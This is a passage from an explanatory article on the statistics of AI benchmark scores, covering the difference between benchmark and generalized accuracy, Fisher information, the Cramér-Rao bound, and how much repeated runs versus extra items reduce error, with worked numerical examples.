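# What repeated runs and more items can and cannot fix in AI capability estimates

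## What a capability estimate is and how it can be wrong

A capability estimate is a measure of how well an AI system performs some kind of task. An evaluator infers it from the system's results on a limited test, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of items. Each item is a question or task with a rule for marking the answer, and a run is one attempt by the system at one item. Each run gets a score, most often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average score over all items, and over any repeated runs, is the percentage that developers announce and leaderboards use to rank systems.

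Every such percentage comes from a table. Stanford's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, describes it as a response matrix, with a row for each system, a column for each item and a result in each cell. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,257 items in the textbook's collection. SWE-bench Verified, in which systems fix reported faults in real software projects, has 500, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, has 89. Some cells hold a fraction instead of a pass or a fail, such as the share of ten attempts that succeeded. For tasks with many steps, each row represents a model plus its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model use tools and recover from errors, so the score describes the two together.

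Repeated runs give several results for each model on each item. Testers of people can rarely do this, because people remember the question, but a language model can start afresh every time. Stanford's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, points out that an evaluator can therefore estimate the probability that a model solves an item by asking it repeatedly, whereas human testing has to make assumptions about that probability. The advantage is limited, because asking the same question a hundred times provides no information about the questions that the benchmark leaves out.

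### Why a score is an inference

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, imagine an evaluator who gives 1,000 questions to 100 models, ranks the models by accuracy, and then has to say whether she has measured anything. She has a score for each model. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is also only a number, but people trust it as a measure of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Nobody has an equally good account of how a benchmark score depends on "reasoning".

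*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that an evaluator who reads a score as evidence of capability already holds a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. For most evaluations, the paper finds, that is classical test theory, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error that averages to zero, and every item counts the same. Item response theory instead gives each item its own difficulty and infers an underlying ability from the pattern of successes. Jo and Wilson applied both theories to seven small open models. The two mostly ranked the models alike, but sometimes differed in how much ability a given score indicated. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a task about word categories as on a task about sarcasm, yet its estimated ability was higher on the first because the word-category questions were harder. Neither result is a mistake, because accuracy and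 estimated ability are estimates of different things.

The same test results can also fit several descriptions of a capability. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a legal test. Good results on it fit "general legal reasoning", but they fit "answering legal questions about a supplied text" just as well, or even "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions lead to the same predictions for every item in the test, but to different ones when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires live research into current law. More items written to the same narrow rule may not help to choose between the descriptions, so a larger benchmark may not support a firmer conclusion about general capability.

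Error bars have the same limit. The confidence intervals in *ASSERT* (2026), which presents a pipeline for auditing generative AI, account for ordinary sampling error but not for errors by the judge that grades the transcripts (the records of the system's behavior under test). They also assume that the transcripts are independent. Extra transcripts make the estimated rate more precise for that particular test design, but the estimate doesn't automatically support a claim about actual users' requests.

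### One percentage, two estimands

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that someone wants to know, as distinct from the observed score. A single benchmark percentage can estimate at least two such quantities, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally distinguish in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is the system's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected score over the wider population of similar items from which the benchmark is a sample.

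*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that for most benchmarks, people care about the ability behind the answers and would not mind if the designers had picked another equally good set of questions. Sometimes only benchmark accuracy matters, and the paper gives the examples of a driving test whose questions are public and a few important open problems that someone wants solved.

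The two estimands need different error bars. An error bar describes how far a result would move if someone repeated the evaluation, which means new runs on the same items for benchmark accuracy and new runs on new items for generalized accuracy. In an example from Wang, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both models are deterministic, so they give the same answers every time. B is certainly better on these 100 questions. But a fresh draw of 100 questions would move either model's count by about 5 (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5), so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that B is better at questions of this kind.

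Real evaluations show the same thing. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, and NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares 95% intervals for some of the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The usual method averages the results over the questions and computes the standard error as their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy, and more runs per item can narrow it. It is much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the standard deviation includes the differences between easy and hard questions, which add no uncertainty if only these questions matter. A third method, the mixed model, gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than either simpler method, but it requires more assumptions about the items.

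The point estimates barely differed between methods, so a reader who looks only at the percentages would miss that the choice of method can change conclusions. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also found that the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may not have been very good. Either way, an evaluator has to use a model's results to estimate how much the items differ in difficulty for that model.

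### The measurement equation

One equation holds these pieces together. For run r on item i,

score_ir = θ + b_i + d + ε_ir

Here θ is generalized accuracy. The offset b_i measures how much easier or harder item i is for this system than the average item in the population, so the offsets average to zero over that population. They may not average to zero over the items in the benchmark, which causes item-sampling error. When d is zero, benchmark accuracy is θ plus the average offset of the benchmark's items. The run noise ε_ir is the variation between attempts at the same item, and it averages to zero over runs.

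The remaining term, d, is the distortion, a systematic shift in scores that does not average to zero over runs or items. A prompt format that hampers the system on every item would produce one. The closest published equivalent is an equation by Jo and Wilson, who add to the classical model separate shifts for the phrasing of the item, for settings such as sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is), and for the surrounding context. The part of the phrasing shift that differs from item to item and cancels on average belongs in b_i, and the rest belongs in d. Jo and Wilson give a reason to expect that some of it will not cancel. Each question normally gets a single phrasing, and the same people or the same pipeline write all of them, so the phrasings are not independent draws from the many ways of asking.

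The between-item variance, σ_b², is the variance of the offsets. The run-noise variance, σ_ε², is the variance between attempts at the same item, averaged over items. If items and runs are drawn independently, the two add up to the total variance of a single score, by the law of total variance. Wang calls these data variance and prediction variance.

Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from repeated attempts at a question and how much comes from differences between questions. In NIST's data, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", where models judge whether an argument is valid. On the penguin questions, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more from one question to another. The reverse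 was true on Formal Fallacies. Repeating runs is therefore more worthwhile on Formal Fallacies than on the penguin questions, even though the average scores are about the same.

For pass/fail scores, the equation describes only the means and variances of the outcomes, not the shape of their distribution, because a score of 0 or 1 cannot be a smooth quantity with a bell-shaped error around it. If the system solves item i with probability p_i, the noise on that item is 1 − p_i on a success and −p_i on a failure. The variance of this noise is p_i(1 − p_i), which depends on the item. An item that the system always solves has no run noise. When d = 0, σ_b² and σ_ε² must sum to θ(1 − θ), however the probabilities vary across items.

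Suppose a system has θ = 0.60, a between-item variance of 0.18 and a run-noise variance of 0.06. The two variances sum to 0.24, which is 0.6 × 0.4, as they must. The benchmark has 200 items, and d is zero for now. One mix that fits these figures exactly is 96 items the system always solves, 56 it never solves and 48 it solves half the time. All of the run noise comes from those 48 items.

Suppose the evaluator runs each item once. For benchmark accuracy, only the run noise counts, so the variance of the average score is 0.06/200 = 0.0003 and the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. For generalized accuracy, the variance is 0.24/200 = 0.0012 and the standard error is 3.5 points. The same 200 results therefore give 95% intervals of about ±3.4 points for benchmark accuracy and ±6.8 points for generalized accuracy. She can't calculate the smaller interval from one run per item, because zeros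 and ones that average 0.60 have a variance of 0.24 however that variance splits between items and runs. To separate the 0.18 from the 0.06, she needs at least a second run on some of the items.

### Bias, variance and RMSE

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at the estimand. The plain average of all the scores is one, and it is the one that almost everybody uses. Its bias is the gap between its average value, over many imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation, and the true value. Its variance is the spread of its values around their own average. To combine the two, write the error as the estimator's distance from its own average plus the distance of that average from the truth. Square the sum and take the mean. The cross term vanishes, because the first distance averages to zero, and what remains is

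mean squared error = bias² + variance

The square root of this is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE, which is in the same units as the score.

Stanford's *Reliability*, a chapter on whether measurements repeat, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings all agree but are all wrong, with a bias of 2, a variance of 0 and a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 2. A second thermometer that is right on average, but whose readings have a standard deviation of two degrees, has the same RMSE. Averaging a hundred independent readings from each reduces the second thermometer's RMSE to 0.2 degrees but leaves the first's at 2. Repeated runs can also reveal variance, as when a colleague re-runs a leaderboard the next day and the top two models swap places, but they don't reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way.

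For the plain average over n items with k runs each, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, the pieces come to

mean squared error = d² + σ_b²/n + σ_ε²/(nk)

An evaluator can raise k by adding runs or raise n by adding items. In the formula, adding runs reduces only the run noise, adding items reduces both variance terms, and neither reduces d². This assumes that items are independent, runs are independent, the distortion is the same size throughout, and marking adds no errors of its own. Evaluations often break at least one of these assumptions. The result also applies only to the plain average. Another estimator might extract more from the same results, up to a limit that the Cramér-Rao bound sets for every unbiased estimator.

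## The best precision that least squares and maximum likelihood can reach

The plain average is one of many rules for turning scores into an estimate. An evaluator could instead take the median, give some items more weight, or pull a surprising result toward the value she expected. She can use estimation theory to work out how much any of these rules could improve on the plain average, given the same results.

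Suppose for now that she draws her items at random from their population, runs each one once, and that the distortion d is zero. Each score is then θ plus an error that combines the item's offset with the run noise. The error has mean zero and variance σ², which is 0.24 in the earlier example of a system with θ = 0.60 and 200 items.

### Least squares and maximum likelihood

Take five items with partial credit, on which a system scores 0.52, 0.61, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.63. Least squares starts with a candidate value m, takes the gap between m and each score, squares the gaps and adds them up. For m = 0.55 the sum is 0.0239. For m = 0.60, which is the average of the five scores, it is 0.0114, and no other value gives a smaller sum. The same happens with any list of n scores x_i whose average is x̄, because

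Σ(x_i − m)² = Σ(x_i − x̄)² + n(x̄ − m)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on m, and the second is zero only when m equals x̄, so the least-squares estimate of a common value is always the average. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds wherever the scores came from.

Maximum likelihood needs a statistical model, which is a formula for how probable each possible result would be if the unknown quantity had a given value. *Statistical Inference* (2016), a set of lecture notes, introduces the method with a backpack of 100 cookies, of which either 10 or 90 are fortune cookies. One cookie is drawn at random and turns out to be a fortune cookie. The probability of that draw is 0.9 if there are 90 fortune cookies and 0.1 if there are 10, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is 90. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown quantity,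 and not the probability that the quantity has a particular value.

For pass/fail items, suppose that each result is a pass with probability p. The likelihood of a particular list with S passes among n independent results is

L(p) = p^S (1 − p)^(n − S)

The log-likelihood peaks at the same p and is easier to handle because it turns the product into a sum. Its slope is S/p − (n − S)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = S/n. With 120 passes on 200 items, the estimate is 0.60, the plain average again. A single p works even for a benchmark on which the system always solves some items and never solves others, as long as the evaluator picks items at random and runs each once. Before she knows which item she has drawn, every result is a pass with probability θ, so p is θ.

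If measurements x_i have Gaussian errors with variance σ² around a common mean μ, the log-likelihood is a constant minus Σ(x_i − μ)²/(2σ²). It is largest where the sum of squares is smallest, so maximum likelihood and least squares both estimate μ by the average of the measurements. Gauss and Laplace were the first to notice this connection, according to *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (de Lima, 2025).

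### The Gauss-Markov theorem

The Gauss-Markov theorem shows that least squares has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimator if the errors average to zero, have equal variances and are uncorrelated. An estimator is linear if it adds up the scores with weights fixed in advance. The errors don't have to be Gaussian, or even independent, so the theorem also covers scores of zero and one.

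De Lima proves the theorem for regression in general, but the proof for a common mean takes only a few lines. If score i has weight w_i, the weights must sum to 1 for the estimate to be unbiased, and the variance of the weighted sum is σ²Σw_i². Each weight can be written as 1/n + c_i, where the c_i sum to zero. The sum of the squared weights is then 1/n + Σc_i², which is smallest when every c_i is zero, so equal weights give the lowest variance.

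Suppose the evaluator gives double weight to 100 of her 200 items, chosen without regard to difficulty. The estimate stays unbiased, but the sum of the squared weights rises from 1/200 to 1/180, so she loses as much precision as she would by discarding 20 items.

The theorem does not cover nonlinear rules such as the median. For a large sample of Gaussian scores, *Statistical Inference* gives the variance of the median as (π/2)σ²/n, about 57% more than that of the average, so the median of 200 scores is about as precise as the average of 127. Another nonlinear rule might still be more precise than the average. Ruling that out requires a lower limit on the variance of every unbiased estimator, which can be derived from the likelihood.

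### Fisher information

The maximum-likelihood estimate of p is 0.60 both for 120 passes on 200 items and for 3 passes on 5 items. With 200 items, the results are 56 times as probable if p is 0.60 as if it is 0.50. With 5 items, they are only 1.1 times as probable, because the likelihood has a much flatter peak.

Fisher information measures how sharp the peak is on average. For a single observation x with probability (or density) f(x; θ), take the slope of the log-likelihood:

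s(x; θ) = ∂ ln f(x; θ)/∂θ

Statisticians call this slope the "score", a term unrelated to test scores. At the true θ, the slope averages to zero over the possible results, and its variance is the Fisher information I(θ). Under mild smoothness conditions, I(θ) also equals the average downward curvature of the log-likelihood. *Statistical Inference* gives the intuition that when the information is large, a small change in θ greatly changes the distribution of the results, so the data can distinguish θ from nearby values.

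For a pass/fail item with pass probability p, the slope of the log-likelihood is 1/p after a pass and −1/(1 − p) after a fail. At p = 0.6, these slopes are 1.67 and −2.5. Their probability-weighted average is zero, so their variance is 0.6 × 1.67² + 0.4 × 2.5² ≈ 4.17. In general, the variance is 1/(p(1 − p)), which here is 1/0.24. For a Gaussian score x with mean μ and known variance σ², the slope is (x − μ)/σ², and its variance, the information, is 1/σ² whatever the mean.

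Information adds up over independent observations. Their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms of the probabilities add, and so do the slopes of those logarithms. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so n independent observations of the same kind have n times the information of one. For the 200 items, that is 200 × 4.17 ≈ 833. Multiplying by n fails without independence. If the second item is a copy of the first and a deterministic system answers both identically, the second result adds no information.

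Under the pass/fail formula, the information per item is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 4, and rises to 21 at p = 0.95, so an accuracy of 95% is easier to estimate than one of 50%. (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that in item response models, which estimate an ability instead of a pass rate, items are most informative when their difficulty is close to the system's ability.) Even at 95% accuracy, though, the estimated failure rate can be imprecise relative to its size. With 200 items, the standard error is 1.5 points, which is almost a third of the 5% failure rate.

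### The Cramér-Rao bound

Under the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below one divided by the Fisher information. TU Berlin's *The Cramer–Rao Lower Bound* traces the bound to three discoveries, by Maurice Fréchet in 1943 (in a less general form), C. R. Rao in 1945 and Harald Cramér in 1946.

Let T be any unbiased estimator computed from the whole data set, let s be the slope of the log-likelihood of that data set, and let I_n(θ) be the variance of s.

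1. Because T is unbiased, its expected value is θ for every θ. If θ rises by a small amount, the expected value of T must rise by the same amount, so its derivative with respect to θ is 1.
2. The expected value of T is a sum (or integral) of T × f over all possible data sets. T itself is a fixed rule that doesn't contain θ, so only f changes with θ, and the derivative of f is s × f. The derivative of the expected value is therefore the expected value of T × s, which must equal 1.
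3. Since s averages to zero, the expected value of T × s is the covariance of T and s.
4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a squared covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances. Hence 1 ≤ Var(T) × I_n(θ), or

Var(T) ≥ 1/I_n(θ)

The argument depends mostly on its first step. A rule that always answers "60%" has zero variance, but the argument excludes it because its expected value doesn't change with θ.

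For Gaussian scores the information is n/σ², and the variance of an unbiased estimator is at least σ²/n. For pass/fail results it is at least p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.6 and 200 independent items, that is 0.24/200 = 0.0012, a standard error of 3.46 percentage points. The plain average has exactly this variance, so it reaches the bound, and it does so in the Gaussian case too. (Noise of another shape can have a lower bound.)

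The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality becomes an equality only when one quantity is a fixed multiple of the other. TU Berlin gives the resulting condition that an unbiased estimator T reaches the bound at every θ if and only if the slope of the log-likelihood equals I_n(θ) × (T − θ). For pass/fail data, the slope is n(x̄ − p)/(p(1 − p)), which has this form with T = x̄, so the average reaches the bound.

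So the evaluator with 200 pass/fail results won't find a better unbiased rule. To get a standard error of 1 point at this accuracy, she needs 0.24/0.01² = 2,400 independent items, whichever unbiased analysis of this kind of data she uses. A different statistical model, such as the mixed model in NIST's study, can help. Its extra assumptions about the items change the likelihood and therefore the information, so its narrower intervals don't contradict the bound, but they are only as trustworthy as those assumptions.

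The bound also depends on which quantity is being estimated. The 3.46 points apply to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, where each item keeps its own pass probability p_i, TU Berlin's version of the bound for several unknowns gives a minimum variance of Σp_i(1 − p_i)/n². The plain average also reaches this bound, with a standard error of 1.7 points.

### Biased estimators and constant offsets

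An estimator with bias b(θ) has the expected value θ + b(θ), so the derivative in the first step of the argument becomes 1 + b′(θ), where b′ is the rate at which the bias changes as θ changes. The rest of the derivation goes through as before and gives

Var(T) ≥ (1 + b′(θ))²/I_n(θ)

If b′ is negative, the variance can fall below the unbiased limit. Suppose the evaluator moves every result a tenth of the way toward 50%, so that she reports 0.9 times the average plus 0.05. The bias is then −0.1 × (θ − 0.5), and b′ is −0.1. At θ = 0.60, the variance drops from 0.0012 to 0.00097, but the rule introduces a bias of 1 point. The RMSE is 3.3 points, slightly better than the plain average's 3.5. At θ = 0.90, the rule has a bias of 4 points and an RMSE of 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the plain average. The rule helps only if the true accuracy is near the value toward which she moves the results.

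This is unavoidable for a single Gaussian mean. De Lima uses the biased form of the bound to show that no other estimator, biased or not, can match the average's mean squared error at every possible true value, and notes that the argument extends to pass/fail data. But for three or more independent Gaussian averages with the same known variance, the James-Stein estimator has a smaller total mean squared error than the plain averages, whatever the true means are. It shrinks all the averages toward a common point, by an amount that depends on how far they lie from it. An evaluator with results from ten benchmarks could reduce her total error this way, although the estimate for a particular benchmark might get worse.

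Unlike shrinkage, a constant offset leaves the Cramér-Rao bound unchanged. Suppose that a system's generalized accuracy is 65%, but a clumsy prompt format lowers it by five points, so that the system passes each randomly drawn item with probability 0.60. If the format lowers accuracy by five points whatever the system's accuracy, the bias of the average is b(θ) = −0.05 for every θ. Then b′ = 0, and the bound on the variance is still 0.0012, the same as for an unbiased estimate. The average still reaches this bound, so an evaluator's standard error will agree with it even though her estimate is centered on 60% instead of 65%.

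The offset reappears only in the mean squared error. Ben-Haim and Eldar (2008), in *A Lower Bound on the Bayesian MSE*, write the bound in this form, which for a single unknown is

mean squared error ≥ (1 + b′(θ))²/I_n(θ) + b(θ)²

With 200 items, the two terms are 0.0012 and 0.0025, and the RMSE is 6.1 points. With 2,000 items, the first term shrinks to 0.00012 and the RMSE is 5.1 points. The Cramér-Rao bound limits only the first term, which is the variance. The second term stays at 0.0025, so no number of items would bring the RMSE below 5 points.

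### When the error falls as 1/√n

The standard error σ/√n is the source of the usual promise that four times as much data will halve the error. For the total error, the promise depends on these conditions:

- The observations are independent. If the 200 items are really 100 pairs, and the system always passes or fails both items of a pair together, the information is that of 100 items and the standard error is 4.9 points instead of 3.5.
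- The estimator is unbiased, or its bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The five-point prompt offset breaks this condition.
- The statistical model is correct. *Statistical Inference* warns that conclusions from maximum likelihood may be very poor if no value of the unknown makes the model fit. Bounds for wrong models do exist, and Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*, review them.
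- The data can identify the quantity, which means that different values of it lead to different distributions of results. An accuracy of 65% with an offset of −5 points gives the same pass rate as an accuracy of 60% with no offset, so if both numbers are unknown, these results can't separate them, however many there are. (In that case the matrix that takes the place of I(θ) has no inverse.)

Maximum-likelihood estimates can also be unstable when the data barely identify the quantity being estimated. *Statistical Inference* gives an example that estimates both the number of attempts and the success rate from five counts of successes (16, 18, 22, 25 and 27). The maximum-likelihood estimate of the number of attempts is 99. Changing the last count from 27 to 28 raises the estimate to 190, because the likelihood is nearly flat around its peak.

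The derivation of the bound also assumes some smoothness and that the range of possible results doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. The bound doesn't apply, for example, when observations are spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum. In that case, the error from using the largest observation to estimate the maximum shrinks faster than 1/√n. Pass/fail results meet these conditions as long as p is strictly between 0 and 1.

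Even when all of this holds, maximum likelihood doesn't always reach the bound. The average reaches it at any sample size in the two cases worked out above, but those cases are special. De Lima proves that, under regularity conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate becomes approximately Gaussian around the true value as n grows, with a variance that approaches 1/I_n(θ). In small samples the estimate can be biased. If the evaluator uses maximum likelihood to estimate the variance of the five partial-credit scores, she divides the sum of squared deviations from their average by 5 and gets 0.0023. For Gaussian scores this estimate is on average 20% too low, and dividing by 4 instead corrects the bias. With 200 scores the shortfall is only 0.5%.

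With few or noisy observations, the bound can be "too optimistic", as Fortunati and colleagues put it. Suppose a system passes 90% of items and an evaluator wants to estimate the log-odds of a pass, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that many statistical models use. With ten items, the bound gives a standard error of about 1.05, but the system has a 35% chance of passing all ten, which would make the maximum-likelihood estimate infinite. With 200 items, the chance of a perfect result is less than one in a billion, and the bound becomes a reasonable guide to the expected error.

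## Repeated runs on the same items

An evaluator who wants a smaller error than the Cramér-Rao bound allows for 200 results needs more results, and the easiest way to get them is to run the same items again. Much of the current advice on doing this goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends asking a language model each question several times, averaging the scores for each question, and computing the standard error from those averages. How much this helps depends on how much of the error came from run noise.

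### The variance of a score from several runs

Suppose the evaluator draws n items at random and runs each one k times, and the system solves item i with probability p_i. Take the average of the k scores on a single item. For a known item, this average has the expected value p_i and the variance p_i(1 − p_i)/k, because the runs are independent. By the law of total variance, its variance over randomly drawn items is the variance of the expected values plus the average of the variances:

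Var(item average) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/k = σ_b² + σ_ε²/k

The score is the average of n independent item averages, which gives the variance part of the mean squared error stated earlier:

Var(score) = (σ_b² + σ_ε²/k)/n

For benchmark accuracy only the run-noise part, σ_ε²/(nk), counts, and repetition can bring it as close to zero as the evaluator likes.

In the running example, σ_b² is 0.18 and σ_ε² is 0.06. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

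| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.46 | 1.73 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.10 | 0.77 |
| 200 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.55 | 0.77 |

Four extra runs per item lower the error for generalized accuracy by about a third of a point. Using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different items would more than halve the error. If the total number of runs B is fixed, the variance is σ_b²/n + σ_ε²/B, and only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, conclude that an evaluator should use every available item once before repeating any. This holds if extra items require nothing beyond the runs themselves.

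### The variance ceiling

The variance ceiling is the variance with one run per item divided by the variance with unlimited runs:

(σ_b² + σ_ε²)/σ_b² = 1 + σ_ε²/σ_b²

In the running example, repeated runs on the same items can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1.33, which shrinks the standard error by at most 13%. Five runs already reduce the variance by a factor of 1.25.

Miller works through a more favorable case, in which pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the run-noise variance is 1/6, so more runs can remove at most two thirds of the total variance (a factor of 3). Two runs per item remove a third, and four remove half. His rule is to stop adding runs once the remaining run noise, σ_ε²/k, is much smaller than the between-item variance, σ_b².

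Real benchmarks can be far from this even spread. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site with an automatic judge. They ran each model on each problem five times with each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3, for a total of 15,840 runs. With the more detailed prompt, the median ceiling over the 14 models with comparable settings was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%. The ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, about 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, which left little run noise to average away.

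The ceiling of 1.34 does not hold for every model and task. Mustahsan and colleagues ran models 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require reasoning and tools. They report the intraclass correlation, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_ε²), which is one divided by the ceiling. Their figures imply a ceiling for GPT-5 with web search of 1.3 on GAIA's easiest level and 1.6 on its hardest. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search passed only 6.6% of its runs, and its ceiling was 3.3.

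Coding agents can also have a higher ceiling than Zhou's median. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. They estimate that one agent, the fine-tuned coding model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, would solve 15.5% of the items in all of five attempts and 47.1% in none, leaving 37% with mixed results. An item with run-noise variance v = p(1 − p) has probability 5v(1 − v) of a mixed result in five runs. Since v is at most 0.25, a mixed share of 37% implies an average run-noise variance between 0.075 and 0.100. At this agent's accuracy of 34.4%, the ceiling is then between 1.5 and 1.8.

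### Why pooling the runs gives the wrong interval

If an evaluator runs 200 items five times each and treats the 1,000 results as independent observations, the calculated standard error is √(0.24/1,000), or 1.55 points. That is half the correct figure for generalized accuracy (3.10 points) and twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy (0.77 points).

Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was a median of 2.05 times too narrow for generalized accuracy and 1.96 times too wide for benchmark accuracy. For GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, but it should have been 18.2 points wide for generalized accuracy and 4.1 for benchmark accuracy. Pooling makes the standard error for generalized accuracy too small by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of runs per item and ρ is the intraclass correlation, so the understatement grows as runs are added. Evaluators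 can avoid this by computing the standard error from item averages, as Miller recommends.

### When only the benchmark's items matter

Repeated runs work well for estimating benchmark accuracy, although the number needed can be large. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts from three models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures. Within a configuration, scores from single passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a true improvement of 2 points between two agents takes about 9 full benchmark runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36 (with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection).

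Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run noise instead of repeating runs. In his example of true-or-false questions with pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to pass or fail each item. This removes the run noise but triples the between-item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run is unchanged, and repeating runs can no longer reduce it. If the pass probabilities are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, setting the temperature to zero also changes the expected score, from 67% to 75%.

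With real agents, the shift from lowering the temperature to zero can be larger, and some noise remains. In Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, DeepSWE-preview with a minimal scaffold averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Qwen3-32B at temperature zero still scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in R2E-Gym, because rounding and the batching of requests can change a word even when sampling is nominally deterministic. In one pair of Qwen3-32B's runs with the minimal scaffold, the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the fault.

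When a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, with no reasoning first, Miller describes a way to remove run noise without repeated runs. The evaluator uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score.

### When another run is worth its cost

The advice to use new items first changes if new items are expensive. Someone has to write each one and check that its marking works, and for tests that should not resemble a model's training data this work never ends. Suppose a new item costs c_p and a run costs c_g. A budget B then buys n = B/(c_p + k·c_g) items, and the variance of the score is

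(σ_b² + σ_ε²/k)(c_p + k·c_g)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k. One, σ_b²c_g·k, grows with k, and the other, σ_ε²c_p/k, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the optimal number of runs, R* in Zhou and colleagues' notation:

R* = √(σ_ε²c_p/(σ_b²c_g))

If an item costs $30 and a run costs 40 cents, R* in the running example is √(0.06 × 30/(0.18 × 0.40)) = 5. A budget of $6,400 buys 200 items with five runs each, for a standard error of 3.10 points. The same budget gives 3.38 points with about 210 items and one run each, and 3.30 with about 168 items and 20 runs each. The standard error changes little near the optimum, so rough cost estimates are enough. Zhou and colleagues found the same for their benchmark, where five runs would be optimal if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. If problems cost ten times that much, using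 five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3% compared with the optimum. If they cost a tenth as much, it would widen the interval by 9%.

### What repeats reveal about the error

Repeating runs improves precision very little on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, so they argue that the main reason to do it there is to find out where the error comes from, which one run per item can't show.

Two runs are enough for a first estimate of σ_ε², which is half the share of items on which the runs disagree. In the running example, the 48 items that the system solves half the time would produce about 24 disagreements among 200 items, or 12%, so the estimate would be about 0.06. To estimate σ_b², the evaluator subtracts σ_ε²/k from the variance of the item averages, because the averages still contain some run noise.

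Leaving out that subtraction makes the items look more different than they are. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for between-item variance that omits it. This probably explains much of the fall in their intraclass correlation for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64, and so part of why they recommend at least 32 runs for complex tasks. Running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the variance of the total scores is also a poor method. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate from item-level disagreements.

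Even with good formulas, a small pilot is imprecise. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two runs on half of their problems and compared it with the ceiling on the other half. The average error was about 0.26, which is large compared with the median ceiling of 1.34. With all five runs, the error was still 0.16 because the two halves contained different problems. An evaluator can learn little more from such a pilot than whether her ceiling is closer to 1.3 or to 3.

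Repeats can also justify a narrower interval without changing the estimate much. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, where the evaluator wants the average over all 4,400 runs but can carry out only 1,100. One run per task would give exactly the right answer if each task's five runs always agreed, but single runs can't show whether they do, so an interval with guaranteed coverage must stay wide. The paper's method uses 880 runs to cover every task once and the other 220 for second runs of randomly chosen tasks. If few of those 220 pairs disagree, that limits how much the unseen runs could change the average. In 15 of 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this method gave narrower intervals on average than picking 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

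### Comparing two models on the same items

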